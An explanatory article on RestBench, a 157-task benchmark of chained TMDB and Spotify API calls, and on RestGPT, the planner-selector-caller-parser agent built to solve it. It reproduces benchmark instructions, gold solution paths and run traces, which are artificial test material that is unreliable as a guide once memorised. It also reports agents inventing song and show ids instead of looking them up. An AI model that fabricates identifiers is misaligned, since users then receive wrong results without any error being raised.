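# RestBench and RestGPT: testing language models on chains of calls to the TMDB and Spotify APIs

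## REST APIs and the first attempts to chain calls with language models

RestBench is a benchmark of 157 plain-English instructions that tests how well language models use web services. Some instructions, such as "Give me the number of movies directed by Sofia Coppola", require a model to query TMDB, an online database of films and television. Others require it to operate Spotify, the music player. Both services are live, and most instructions take more than one request. *RestGPT* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark together with a program, also called RestGPT, that lets a language model plan and make the requests.

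Much of the difficulty in chaining API calls is putting them in the right order. A later request often needs an identifier that only an earlier one can supply, so a model can choose sensible requests and still fail by making them in the wrong order.

### What a REST call consists of

A REST API lets programs use a web service's data and functions over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Each resource, such as a film or a playlist, has its own address. The caller sends a request to that address with a method: GET to read, POST to create or add, PUT to set or replace, or DELETE to remove. Requests are stateless, meaning the service keeps no record of the caller's earlier requests, so the caller has to include any earlier results that a new request needs.

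An endpoint is one method plus one address pattern. For example, GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits is the TMDB endpoint that returns a film's cast and crew. The braces mark a path parameter, which the caller must replace with a real value. Other values, such as search words or a language, go at the end of the address as query parameters, many of which are optional. Song and colleagues count each endpoint as one "API", so by their count one company's service can contain more than a hundred APIs.

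To find out which endpoints exist, a program can read the service's OpenAPI Specification (OAS, formerly Swagger), a machine-readable document with an entry for each of them. An entry gives the path, the method, a description of what the endpoint does, the parameters with their types and defaults, the possible errors, and the response schema, which lays out the structure of the data that will come back. Some entries also include a sample response. Song and colleagues reproduce the entry for TMDB's film search, which in abridged form looks like this:

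```
GET /search/movie
  parameters
    query      string, required
    language   string, default en-US
    page       integer, default 1
    year       integer
  response
    results    list of films, each with
      id             integer
      title          string
      release_date   string
    total_results    integer
```

Before sending any requests, a program can learn from the schema that every search result will include an integer named id, but not what that integer will be.

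Calls come in chains because an endpoint may need an id when the caller has only a title. TMDB's guide for developers, *Search & Query For Details*, describes searching first and then fetching details as a common workflow, using the film title "Jack Reacher" as an example. The search returns a list whose first item is *Jack Reacher: Never Go Back*, with the id 343611. The caller then puts this id into GET /movie/{movie_id} and sends GET /movie/343611. TMDB's *Movie Details*, the reference page for that endpoint, lists the id as a required integer, so the caller can't use the title instead. The second call is a dependent call, meaning that the caller can't make it correctly until the first has returned. TMDB lets callers combine several requests about one film, which shortens the chain, but the combined request still needs the film's id.

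A programmer only has to read the documentation once to learn the correct order of the two calls, but a language model has to work it out each time it receives an unfamiliar request and a list of endpoint descriptions.

### Plans written before the first call

By the spring of 2023, several systems let language models use a small number of outside tools. Song and colleagues counted 15 tools in Chameleon and 24 types of task in HuggingGPT, two prominent systems. Most such systems also relied on interfaces made specially for them. Both Chameleon and HuggingGPT used offline planning, in which the model writes the whole list of calls before the system makes any of them.

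*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT to divide a user's request among specialised models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ChatGPT first writes a list of tasks, each with a name, a number, its arguments and the numbers of any tasks it depends on. One example in the prompt starts from a photograph and the text "a girl reading a book". Task 0 detects the pose in the photograph, and task 1 generates a new image from that pose and the text. The plan uses a placeholder for the output of task 0 as task 1's input image, and HuggingGPT replaces the placeholder with the actual file once task 0 has finished.

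An offline plan can contain a dependent call. In HuggingGPT's format, the plan for the Jack Reacher query would be a search followed by a request for details, with a placeholder for the id. Such a plan fails when the list of steps turns out to be wrong.

Chameleon makes the limitation easy to see, because Lu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, wrote the procedure out formally. A planner $\mathcal{P}$ receives the query $x_0$, an instruction $\mathcal{I}$, an inventory of modules $\mathcal{M}$, constraints on their order $\mathcal{G}$ and a few examples $\mathcal{D}$, and produces a sequence of modules:

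$$p = M^1, \dots, M^T \leftarrow \mathcal{P}(x_0; \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{D})$$

The system then runs the modules one after another:

$$y^t \leftarrow M^t(x^{t-1}; c^{t-1})$$

Here $y^t$ is the output of step $t$, $x^{t-1}$ the current input, and $c^{t-1}$ a cache of what earlier steps produced. Each module can therefore use earlier results, but the planner's formula doesn't include $y^t$, so nothing that happens during execution can change the sequence of modules. This did little harm on the tasks that Lu and colleagues chose, because the question alone is often enough to determine which modules are needed. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, Chameleon correctly answered 86.54% of the questions on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with text and images, and 98.78% on TabMWP, a set of mathematics problems about tables.

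The closest forerunner of RestGPT came from LangChain, an open-source library for building software around language models. Its OpenAPI agent takes the OAS of any service and tries to use it to carry out a user's request. Spotify was the first worked example. A download log on the agent's documentation page, *OpenAPI Toolkit*, is dated 31 March 2023, more than two months before the first RestGPT paper. The developer who contributed the agent explained in LangChain's change log, which survives in a mirror as *Commit Graph* (2023), that Spotify was chosen because its specification had more than 60 endpoints. The developer considered the specifications behind ChatGPT's plugins, which had only a few endpoints, unrealistically small.

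The Spotify specification was 80,326 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), more than GPT-4 could then take in at once. LangChain therefore split the work between a planner, which decides what endpoints to call, and a controller, which decides how to call them. In the source code, the planner receives only the name and a short description of each endpoint, and the controller receives full documentation only for the endpoints in the plan. RestGPT later divided the specification among its modules in a similar way, and Song and colleagues say LangChain's agent inspired some of their prompts.

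The documentation shows GPT-4 handling a request to make a playlist named "Machine Blues" with the first song from *Kind of Blue*. Its plan has five calls:

1. GET /search, to find the album
2. GET /albums/{id}/tracks, to list its tracks
3. GET /me, to find out the user's id
4. POST /users/{user_id}/playlists, to set up an empty playlist
5. POST /playlists/{playlist_id}/tracks, to add the song

Three of these calls depend on earlier ones. The second needs the album's id from the first, the fourth needs the user's id from the third, and the fifth needs both the new playlist's id and the song's id. GPT-4 put all the calls in the right order before seeing any response from Spotify, and the controller passed the ids between calls as it ran them. LangChain's *API PLANNER PROMPT* helps with this. Its examples, at least in the wording now online, repeatedly fetch a user's id before calling an endpoint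 with that id in its address.

LangChain's agent does not plan purely offline, however. Its *API_ORCHESTRATOR_PROMPT* instructs the model to plan first, execute second and pass the plan on unaltered, but the agent can make a new plan after a failure. In another example from the documentation, the user wants a short piece of advice from one of OpenAI's text models. The first attempt fails because the request lacks a required parameter, so the agent returns to the planner. It goes through three plans before it gets the advice.

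### Reasoning between calls

In online planning, a model chooses each step after seeing the results of the steps before it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, in which the model alternates between short written reasoning and actions. It uses the reasoning to form and update a plan and to handle exceptions, and the actions to get outside information. Yao and colleagues tested the method on question answering and fact checking with a simple Wikipedia API. They reported that it reduced the invented facts and accumulating errors they saw when a model reasoned without looking anything up.

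Researchers dispute how much the interleaved reasoning contributes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests of GPT models on AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The models did significantly better with other arrangements of the reasoning than with ReAct's own, and performance stayed level or improved when the guidance was weaker or even irrelevant. The dispute matters less for chained API calls, because a dependent call needs the previous result whether or not the model writes out reasoning in between.

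### The Dark Knight comparison

In the first version of the RestGPT paper, Song and colleagues compared three approaches on the question "Who was the lead actor in the movie The Dark Knight?". LangChain's agent served as the offline planner. The other two were a version of ReAct that they had adapted to REST APIs and RestGPT, which plans online but separates writing a sub-task from choosing an endpoint. All three ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

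| Step | LangChain (plan only) | ReAct | RestGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET /movie/{movie_id}, to get the film's id | GET /search/movie: the id is 155 | GET /search/movie: the id is 155 |
| 2 | GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits, to get cast and crew | GET /movie/{movie_id}: the title is *The Dark Knight* | GET /movie/155/credits: a list of actors' ids, beginning with 3894 |
| 3 | GET /person/{person_id}, to get the lead actor's id | GET /person/{person_id}, with no id to fill in | GET /person/3894: Christian Bale |
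| 4 | GET /person/{person_id}, to get the actor's details | | Ends with the answer |

LangChain's plan is circular because its first step calls an endpoint that requires the film's id in order to get that same id. GET /search/movie would have supplied it. The third step makes the same mistake with the actor's id. A placeholder like HuggingGPT's would not fix the plan, because no earlier step produces the film's id.

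ReAct got past this point and found the film. Although it could see the result of each call before choosing the next, it then fetched the film's general details instead of the credits. It got only the title it had started from, and went on to request an actor whose id it did not have. Song and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were poor at simultaneously planning, understanding the endpoints and choosing among them, and used this to argue for RestGPT's separate modules.

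In a second comparison, the request was to add the last song of *The Dark Side of the Moon* to the Spotify playback queue. LangChain's plan contained two unnecessary calls and used GET /tracks/{id} to find the song, which again requires the id it is supposed to find. ReAct searched for the album's title and accepted a made-up song id as the result. RestGPT found the album, listed its tracks and queued the last one.

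These cases prove less about offline planning than Song and colleagues suggest. They write that LangChain's agent could not correct its error because it had no feedback mechanism, but LangChain's documentation shows the agent requesting a new plan after a failed run, and the comparison shows only its initial plan. LangChain also demonstrated its agent with GPT-4, and its developer had noted that GPT-3, the family to which text-davinci-003 belongs, was less robust. In a Spotify request involving the first song of *Kind of Blue*, GPT-4 correctly planned to list the album's tracks. With the same agent, text-davinci-003 left out that step in a request involving the last song of *The Dark Side of the Moon*. This is only one example for each model, but the weaker model may account for much of the failure.

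The appendix of the same paper contains a better argument for online planning, an example in which RestGPT makes the same mistake as LangChain. The user wants a song by Lana Del Rey in "my first playlist", and RestGPT tries to get the playlist's id from GET /playlists/{playlist_id}. Spotify returns a 404 error because the playlist id is invalid. RestGPT then switches to GET /me/playlists, which lists the user's playlists without needing an id, and completes the task.

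### From demonstrations to a benchmark

The first version of the paper appeared in June 2023. It connected RestGPT to 135 TMDB endpoints and 71 Spotify endpoints, and its evidence consisted of a handful of worked examples like the ones above, with no success rates. The abstract nonetheless claimed "strong robustness", while the section on limitations conceded that robustness on complex instructions was still insufficient. (The name has also caused some confusion: *RESTGPT* is an unrelated tool for testing REST APIs, which *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve REST API Testing* (2023) introduced later that year.)

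The second version, in August 2023, added RestBench, which made it possible to count successes and failures. Song and colleagues compared RestGPT with four methods that they had reimplemented and fitted with RestGPT's own component for making calls: ReAct; an offline planner in the style of HuggingGPT and Chameleon; and DEPS and Reflexion, which revise their plans after feedback. A new case study about creating a playlist replaced the Dark Knight example and showed much the same faults. The offline plan uses a user's id before obtaining it, and ReAct takes six calls to do what RestGPT does in four.

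## The RestBench tasks and how their solution paths were annotated

Song and colleagues needed a fixed set of tasks, each with a correct solution, to count how often a model made mistakes like these. They chose TMDB to test whether a model can look things up in a specialised database, and Spotify to test whether it can control an application on a user's behalf.

RestBench uses 54 of TMDB's 135 endpoints and 40 of Spotify's 71. The RestGPT paper describes these as the "commonly used" ones but does not explain the basis for this judgement. The TMDB endpoints cover films, television, actors and images. The Spotify endpoints let a program search the catalogue, get recommendations, manage playlists and control playback.

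### From endpoints to instructions

Six researchers in natural language processing wrote the instructions. They started with a combination of endpoints and then thought of a request that would need it. For each instruction they also wrote a gold solution path, the ordered list of endpoints that solves it. Two more researchers checked that each instruction was solvable and its path correct. RestBench has 10 pairs of instruction and path per service for development, and a test set of 100 pairs for TMDB and 57 for Spotify. The usual figure of 157 counts only the test set.

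Song and colleagues call the instructions typical of what users frequently ask, but they offer no evidence for this. Their method gives some reason to doubt it, because they started from what the services could do rather than from records of real requests. The wording, at least, is informal enough to pass for a user's, as in "What is the name of the song I playing right now?"

Starting from endpoints guarantees that every instruction has a solution within the service, but as a result RestBench never tests whether a model can recognise a request it has no means of fulfilling.

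*Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* (2024), which adapted the TMDB half of RestBench for planning experiments, reports that only 46 of the 54 endpoints appear in any solution. The other eight serve only as distractors in the list of endpoints given to the model.

RestBench has 157 tasks, which Song and colleagues concede is small by machine learning standards. More than a year later, Pesl, Mathew and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced System Integration*, still chose it as the most extensive benchmark available for their work on finding the right endpoints in OpenAPI documents. They also considered API-Bank, another benchmark of tool use, but found its published code incomplete.

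### How long the paths are

Song and colleagues use the length of the gold path as their measure of how complex an instruction is. The test set breaks down as follows:

| Calls in the gold path | TMDB | Spotify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 66 | 18 |
| 3 | 27 | 22 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Total instructions | 100 | 57 |
| Average length | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 100 TMDB instructions, 71 need at most two calls, so a model that can find an id and use it once has the basic skill for a large part of the TMDB set. The Spotify tasks are more demanding, since 31 of the 57 instructions need three or four calls.

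No gold path has more than four calls, and only 11 of the 157 instructions need four, two on TMDB and nine on Spotify. The success rate on four-call TMDB tasks can therefore only be 0, 50 or 100%, which makes it nearly useless for comparing systems. The five-call plan in LangChain's "Machine Blues" example is longer than any gold path in the test set.

A gold path can also be shorter than a successful run. For the RestBench question about the lead actor in *The Dark Knight*, *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* gives the gold path as GET /search/movie, then GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits. In the earlier comparison, RestGPT made a third call to get the actor's name. That call was unnecessary because a film's credits include people's names as well as their ids.

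### Why the annotators wrote paths and not answers

Song and colleagues annotated each RestBench instruction with the route to its answer. Most question-answering benchmarks store a correct answer and compare the model's answer with it, but this doesn't work well for live services, where answers can change. The answer to "Who is the director of today's most trending movie?" may be different tomorrow, but the way to find it is still to get the list of trending films and then look up the credits of the one at the top. Song and colleagues claim only that the paths of "most" instructions remain stable.

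Even questions that don't mention a date can have answers that change. When RestGPT was asked to count the films directed by Sofia Coppola, it got a list from TMDB and answered 14. That number will rise whenever TMDB adds another film to her directing credits. RestGPT also found that Martin Scorsese directed Leonardo DiCaprio's latest film, *Killers of the Flower Moon*, but that answer holds only until DiCaprio's next film.

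Annotators could not have written down answers to many of the Spotify tasks in advance. Some answers, such as the name of the song currently playing, depend on the user, and some tasks, such as skipping to the next track, require an action instead of an answer.

As a result of this choice, the annotations contain very little. *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* reports that each record consists of a request and its sequence of endpoints, and uses GPT-4 to infer the missing description of each step. The gold paths also leave the placeholders in the addresses unfilled, so they show which endpoints to call but not what values to send.

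### Two gold paths

Song and colleagues print one gold path for each service. In the listings below, the numbered lines are the paths as annotated in 2023, and the indented lines show where each value comes from.

The path for the director of today's most trending film has two calls:

```
1. GET /trending/{media_type}/{time_window}
     from the instruction:  media_type = movie
                            time_window = day
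     returns:               a list of films, each with an id

2. GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits
     from call 1:           movie_id = the top film's id
     returns:               cast and crew, with the director
```

Both addresses contain blanks, but only the second call depends on an earlier one. The caller can fill the two blanks in the first address from the words "today's" and "movie".

A model can still make a mistake in the first call. TMDB's documentation describes a version of the trending call that returns films, television shows and people together. If a model requested this mixed list, the top result might be a television show, whose id would be the wrong kind for the second call. The gold path contains no values, so it is the same whether the model requested only films or all three types.

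The Spotify path is for making a playlist of three Mariah Carey songs and naming it "Love Mariah". It has four calls, and Spotify's later changes to its service broke it:

```
1. GET /search
     from the instruction:  the artist's name
     returns:               songs, each with an id

2. GET /me
     returns:               the user's profile, with the user's id

3. POST /users/{user_id}/playlists
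     from call 2:           user_id
     from the instruction:  the playlist's name
     returns:               an empty playlist, with its id

4. POST /playlists/{playlist_id}/tracks
     from call 3:           playlist_id
     from call 1:           the ids of three songs
```

The request never mentions a user id, so a model has to infer from the address of the third endpoint that it needs one, and then find another endpoint that supplies it. In the first version of the paper, Song and colleagues show RestGPT doing this on a similar request that didn't specify the number of songs. It set out to create the playlist, but the endpoint required a user id, so it called GET /me first.

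The first call returns the song ids, but they aren't needed until the fourth, so the model must keep them through the calls about the user and the playlist. In Song and colleagues' example, RestGPT sent the ids in the body of the fourth request, which is the data that accompanies a POST, rather than in its address. The gold path therefore shows a blank for the playlist's id but no sign that the call needs songs from the search, so blanks in the addresses don't reliably show which calls depend on which.

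The order of the four calls is also partly arbitrary. GET /me has to come before the call that creates the playlist, which has to come before the call that adds the songs, but the search can happen at any point before the songs are added. Three orders are therefore correct, and the annotators wrote down one of them. This affects scoring because a run matches only if it contains the gold calls in the gold order.

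### Dependent chains and lists of actions

Path length is a weak indicator of how much the calls in a task depend on one another. The table below shows four more instructions, shortened, with the calls RestGPT made to complete them successfully. They come from Song and colleagues' worked examples for the two RestBench services.

| Instruction | Calls | Values passed between calls |
|---|---|---|
| Count the films directed by Sofia Coppola | GET /search/person, then GET /person/{person_id}/movie_credits | Coppola's id |
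| Name the director of Leonardo DiCaprio's latest film | GET /search/person, then GET /person/{person_id}/movie_credits, then GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits | DiCaprio's id, then the film's id |
| Add "Summertime Sadness" to my first playlist | GET /me/playlists, then GET /search, then POST /playlists/{playlist_id}/tracks | The playlist's id and the song's id, both to the last call |
| Set the volume to 60 and skip to the next track | PUT /me/player/volume, then POST /me/player/next | None |

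The DiCaprio task is the strictest chain of the four because each call needs a value from the one before, so only one order is possible. TMDB returns all of DiCaprio's film credits, and RestGPT had to pick out the latest film before it could request that film's director. If it had picked the wrong film, the third call would still have worked, because the id would have been valid, and RestGPT would have given the wrong director without seeing an error.

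The "Summertime Sadness" task also takes three calls, but the model can make the first two in either order. One looks up a playlist and the other looks up a song, and the last call needs both.

In the volume task, neither call uses the other's output. The user supplies the number 60, and skipping a track requires no id. A model could write both calls in advance, so offline planning would work as well as online planning here. The order of the calls also has little meaning, because Spotify does not guarantee that it will execute player commands in the order they are sent, according to its reference pages for the two endpoints, *Set Playback Volume* and *Skip To Next*.

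The volume task and the Sofia Coppola task both take two calls, but only the Coppola task tests whether a model can use the result of one call to make another. Song and colleagues do not separate the two kinds in their statistics. Of the 157 test instructions, 144 have a gold path with more than one call, so at most 144 have dependent calls. The number is lower if some of these are lists of separate actions, like the volume task.

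Some tasks mix values from the user with values the model has to look up. One instruction asks for a photo from the second episode of the first season of *The Witcher*. TMDB's address for an episode includes the show's id, the season number and the episode number. The user has supplied the last two, so the model only needs to search for the id.

The published statistics also don't separate tasks that only read information from tasks that change something. *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* describes the TMDB half as searching for films and getting recommendations, and all the TMDB calls in the examples above use GET. Spotify has both kinds of task. Asking for the name of the current song changes nothing, but the playlist, volume and skip tasks all change the user's account or player. Failed attempts at these tasks can leave unwanted changes. For example, if a model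 fails after the first three calls of the "Love Mariah" path, the user is left with an empty playlist called "Love Mariah", and running the task again from the start would create another.

### Running the tasks on live accounts

Song and colleagues released their code on 29 August 2023, the day after the second version of the paper. Testers had to enter access keys for OpenAI, TMDB and Spotify in a configuration file. A single script then ran all the TMDB instructions in sequence.

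Spotify took more work. The tester had to have the application open on a device because the playback tasks operate a real player. Spotify sends a volume command to the active device unless the caller specifies another. It accepts commands to change the volume or skip a track only from users who pay for Spotify Premium.

The tester also had to run the Spotify instructions one at a time, changing the instruction number in the script by hand before each run. Song and colleagues do not explain why in their README, the repository's setup guide. Separate runs do let the tester check the account in between, which is useful because one task can change the conditions for the next. For instance, skipping a track changes the correct answer to a question about the song now playing.

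The repository includes a script, init_spotify.py, to prepare the account. Song and colleagues warned above the command that "this will remove all your data from spotify!" Anyone using the script therefore needed a spare account, or one whose playlists they were willing to lose.

They also marked this step as optional, so different research groups could run the same instructions on accounts with different contents. An account's contents don't affect a search for Mariah Carey's songs, but a model cannot carry out "Add Summertime Sadness by Lana Del Rey in my first playlist" as written if the account has no playlists.

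## How RestGPT plans and carries out a chain of calls

RestGPT, the agent that Song and colleagues built for such instructions, consists of four prompts for one language model, plus ordinary code that passes text between them and sends the requests. Separate prompts have the model act as planner, API selector, caller and parser. The caller and parser together form the executor. Most of their experiments used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with the temperature set to 0 so that its output varied as little as possible.

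None of these modules reads the whole OpenAPI Specification. Song and colleagues divided the document by job:

| Module | What it reads | Part of the OAS it sees | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's instruction, earlier sub-tasks and their results | None | The next sub-task in plain English, or the final answer |
| API selector | The current sub-task and earlier results | The name and description of every endpoint | The endpoint to call and the purpose of the call |
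| Caller | The selector's plan and earlier results | Full documentation, but only for endpoints in the plan | The request, and a question for the parser |
| Parser | The caller's question and its description of the response | The response schema of the endpoint | Python code that extracts the answer |

The planner writes a coarse plan, which is the next sub-task in plain language, without seeing any endpoints. The selector then looks for an endpoint that can do the sub-task and produces a fine plan of one or more API calls. Song and colleagues call this coarse-to-fine planning.

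### The planning loop

At each step $t$, RestGPT produces a sub-task $p_t$, an API plan $a_t$ and a result $r_t$. If $q$ is the user's instruction and $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ are the planner, selector and executor, the rules are:

$$p_t \leftarrow \mathcal{P}(q; p_1, r_1, \dots, p_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

$$a_t \leftarrow \mathcal{S}(p_t; r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

$$r_t \leftarrow \mathcal{E}(a_t; r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

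The planner writes each sub-task from the instruction and the full history of sub-tasks and results. The selector turns the sub-task into an API plan, and the executor carries out the plan and returns a short piece of text. Unlike Chameleon's planner formula, the rules for all three include the earlier results, so each new step can take account of what the service has returned.

The instruction $q$ appears only in the first rule. The selector and the executor do not receive the user's own words, so the planner has to put everything they need into the sub-task. If the user asks for three songs and the planner leaves out the number, the other modules cannot recover it. The planner's prompt discourages pronouns for the same reason. In the released code, Song and colleagues tell the model to write "Martin Scorsese (1032)" instead of "this person", which gives the selector both the name and the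 id.

Since the planner can't see the endpoints, it also can't tell how many calls a sub-task will take. An API plan may contain several calls, but in the traces that Song and colleagues print, each plan contains only one. RestGPT therefore needs a way to keep working on an unfinished sub-task. If the planner judges that the last result did not complete $p_t$, it writes "continue", and the selector follows a different rule:

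$$a_{t+1} \leftarrow \mathcal{S}(p_t, p_{t+1}; r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}; a_t, r_t)$$

Here $p_{t+1}$ is the "continue" message. The selector takes this message as input, along with the unfinished sub-task ($p_t$), the plan already tried ($a_t$), and its result ($r_t$). The executor then works as before. When the planner judges that the whole instruction is complete, it outputs the "end" signal with the final answer, and the loop stops.

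In the first version of the paper, the "continue" message was usually just that one word. By the second version, it could also restate the sub-task with any new information. For example, when the user asked about Leonardo DiCaprio's latest film, the first call returned only DiCaprio's id. The planner then sent the selector a "continue" message that restated the sub-task of finding his latest film, with the id 6193 added after his name.

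The planner can make this judgement only if it knows what the last call did. In the later prompt, each result therefore includes the name of the endpoint that produced it, and the instructions tell the planner to pay attention to that name. In the prompt's example, the sub-task is to add a song to a playlist. If the result is a playlist's id from GET /me/playlists, RestGPT has found the playlist but has not yet added the song. Without the endpoint's name, the planner might think the id meant that the song had been added.

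### The "Love Mariah" playlist

The table below summarises Song and colleagues' trace of the "Love Mariah" run, an example of the loop from the first version of the paper. Endpoints are spelled as in the gold path.

| Step | Planner's sub-task or signal | Selector's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for songs by Mariah Carey | GET /search | The songs' ids |
| 2 | Create a playlist named "Love Mariah" | GET /me | The user's id |
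| 3 | Continue | POST /users/{user_id}/playlists | The new playlist's id |
| 4 | Add the songs to the playlist | POST /playlists/{playlist_id}/tracks | Success |
| 5 | End, with a message to the user | | |

At step 2, the selector has only song ids, so it chooses GET /me to get the missing user id. This call doesn't create a playlist, so the planner outputs "continue".

The revised rule now applies with $t = 2$:

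$$a_3 \leftarrow \mathcal{S}(p_2, p_3; r_1; a_2, r_2)$$

The selector again receives the sub-task of creating a playlist ($p_2$), along with the call to GET /me ($a_2$) and the user's id ($r_2$). It can now choose the endpoint that creates the playlist. The song ids from step 1 are still available at step 4 because the selector and the executor receive all earlier results.

TMDB tasks can have the same kind of gap. When a user asked for war films directed by Steven Spielberg, the planner's first step was to find Spielberg's id, and its second was to find his war films. TMDB identifies genres by number, so for the second step the selector first called GET /genre/movie/list to get the number for war, 10752. After a "continue", it called GET /discover/movie with that number and Spielberg's id.

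That last call filtered by crew membership, not by director, so it could also have returned a war film that Spielberg worked on in another role. Both films RestGPT named, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Schindler's List*, were correct.

#### Examples in the prompts

Song and colleagues present step 2 of the "Love Mariah" trace as an example of the selector correctly recognising that one endpoint depends on another. In their released code, however, they prompt the selector to get the user's id from GET /me before calling /users/{user_id}/playlists. This weakens their interpretation, because the prompt already includes the dependency that the trace is supposed to show the model working out.

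The planner's prompt gives even more help. One of its worked examples creates a playlist called "Love Coldplay" with the band's most popular songs. Like the "Love Mariah" trace, it calls GET /me, creates the playlist and adds the songs. Another example sets the volume to 20 and skips to the next track, and the RestBench instruction is to do the same with the volume at 60. The model could succeed at these two tasks largely by copying the examples and changing the details.

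The prompts printed in the paper have a placeholder where these examples go, so someone who read only the paper would not see the overlap. Song and colleagues do not say whether the June trace used the same examples. The selector's prompt from that time, as printed, contains only a general instruction to call an API for any id the model doesn't have.

These examples also qualify the claim that RestGPT can connect to any REST service in a "plug-and-play" way. The code has separate examples for TMDB and Spotify. Hasegawa, an intern at the Japanese company Carnot who wrote a guide to RestGPT, pointed out that a developer would have to write new examples for each additional application.

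#### Copying ids

In RestGPT, the model copies ids from one call to the next, whereas HuggingGPT uses placeholders. The selector writes the ids into its plan, and the caller copies them into the request. A Spotify song id is a string of 22 apparently random letters and digits, and the search in the "Love Mariah" task could return up to 20 songs. The selector's prompt includes the instruction to "copy the id faithfully".

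The printed trace contains a copying error. The first song's id has 22 characters in the search result but only 21 in the final request, which is missing a 9. That request's address also has "playlist" where Spotify's endpoint has "playlists", yet the trace shows the request succeeding. Song and colleagues probably tidied or retyped the trace for the figure, so it is better evidence of how the modules divide the work than of exactly what RestGPT sent to Spotify.

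### From a plan to a request

The caller receives the selector's plan and the documentation for the endpoints in it. If the plan is to get a film's title from GET /movie/{movie_id}, for instance, the caller sees the entry for that endpoint and no others. It then writes out the request. For the first step of "Love Mariah", its output amounts to this:

```
method             GET
address            https://api.spotify.com/v1/search
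parameters         q      artist:Mariah Carey
                   type   track
                   limit  20
response contains  a list of tracks by Mariah Carey
question           what are the ids of the tracks?
```

The first three items go to Requests, a Python library that sends HTTP requests. For a POST request, the caller also writes the data to send, such as the name of the new playlist. The parser uses the last two items, which describe what the response contains and what to extract from it.

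The caller has little freedom to change the plan. Its prompt in the August version instructs the model to carry out the plan faithfully and not to "get clever" by inventing extra steps.

#### Output instructions

Song and colleagues call the caller's question its output instructions. The planner receives only the text that the executor returns, not a service's full response, so any information the instructions don't request is lost.

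This probably explains the unnecessary third call in the Dark Knight example, where the executor returned the actors' ids without their names. Similarly, when a user wanted a film like *In the Mood for Love*, the caller requested only the id of the first similar film, so RestGPT needed another call to get the title, *Things to Do in Denver When You're Dead*.

The August prompt requires more detailed output instructions, which should be as verbose as possible and request both ids and names for anything the model will report to the user. In the DiCaprio task, the caller accordingly requested the name and id of the latest film, so RestGPT could use the id in the next call and the name in its answer.

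#### Retrying after an error

The caller can try again if the service rejects a request. According to *API calls*, a page in Spotify's developer documentation, a failed request returns a status code and a short message about the cause. For example, a request for a track that doesn't exist returns the code 400 and the message "invalid id".

Song and colleagues show the caller using such a message when a user asks for a Michael Jackson song. Its first search includes a market parameter, which should be a country code, but leaves the value empty. Spotify returns a 400 error because the market code is invalid. The caller repeats the search with the market set to "US", and Spotify returns a list of songs. The caller corrects the error within the executor, so the planner doesn't have to write a new sub-task.

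Changing a parameter does not help if the selector has chosen the wrong endpoint, as it did in the Lana Del Rey task described earlier. The caller had no playlist id and sent the address with "{playlist_id}" still in it, despite the instruction in its prompt not to include braces in an address. After the 404 error, the planner wrote "continue", and the selector chose a different endpoint.

RestGPT can therefore recover from a mistake by having the caller correct the request or by having the planner send the selector back to find another endpoint. In both examples, the mistake was obvious because Spotify returned an error.

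### Why the parser writes code

A REST service usually returns far more data than the task needs. Song and colleagues have the parser write a short Python program to extract the answer instead of reading the whole response. The parser bases the program on the response schema, which it can read without seeing the response.

Song and colleagues compare the two methods on a request for the films directed by Lee Chang-dong, a South Korean director. TMDB's record of his film credits runs to 694 lines and includes films on which he had other jobs. Part of the schema and the main line of the parser's code look like this:

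```
schema    crew: a list of films, each with
            title        string
            department   string
            job          string

code      movies_directed = [movie['title'] for movie in data['crew']
                             if movie['job'] == 'Director']
```

The code checks the job in every entry and keeps only the films that list Lee as director. The results of the two methods were:

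| Film | Model reads the response | Model writes code |
|---|---|---|
| *Green Fish* | Omitted | Included |
| *Peppermint Candy* | Included | Included |
| *Oasis* | Included | Included |
| *Secret Sunshine* | Included | Included |
| *Poetry* | Included | Included |
| *Burning* | Included | Included |
| *To the Starry Island* | Wrongly included | Excluded |
| *A Single Rider* | Wrongly included | Excluded |

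When the model read the response directly, it gave seven titles, two of them wrong, and missed *Green Fish*. *To the Starry Island* is an easy film to get wrong because TMDB lists it under the department "Directing", although Lee's job on it was assistant director. The code avoids this confusion by testing the job field for an exact match, which is as reliable late in a long response as at the start.

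Song and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate the advantage. When they tested RestGPT on the whole benchmark without the code-writing parser, its success rate fell on both services.

Writing code from a schema has its own weakness because the schema gives the names and types of the fields but not their possible values. The schema lists job as a string, but the model has to guess that TMDB writes "Director". If the model had written "director" in lowercase, the program would have run normally and found no films. The June version of the prompt had room for a sample response, which could have shown the correct value, but the version printed in August does not.

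If the parsing code raises an error when it runs, RestGPT falls back on asking the model to read the API response directly. Code that runs but extracts the wrong information does not trigger this fallback.

A change of model can also break the parser. Hasegawa ran the released code and found that it worked on a variety of instructions with text-davinci-003. GPT-4 wrapped its programs in Markdown, the formatting that chatbots use to display code, which caused an error when RestGPT tried to run them, though the code itself may have been correct.

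### Two failures without an error message

Song and colleagues also publish two failed runs, and in both of them every call shown was one that the service accepted.

The first instruction was to get a photo from the second episode of the first season of *The Witcher*. RestGPT should have started by searching for the show's id. The selector instead chose GET /tv/63926/season/1/episode/2, with a show id it had made up. Its prompt explicitly forbids making up ids and tells the model to call another API if it doesn't have one.

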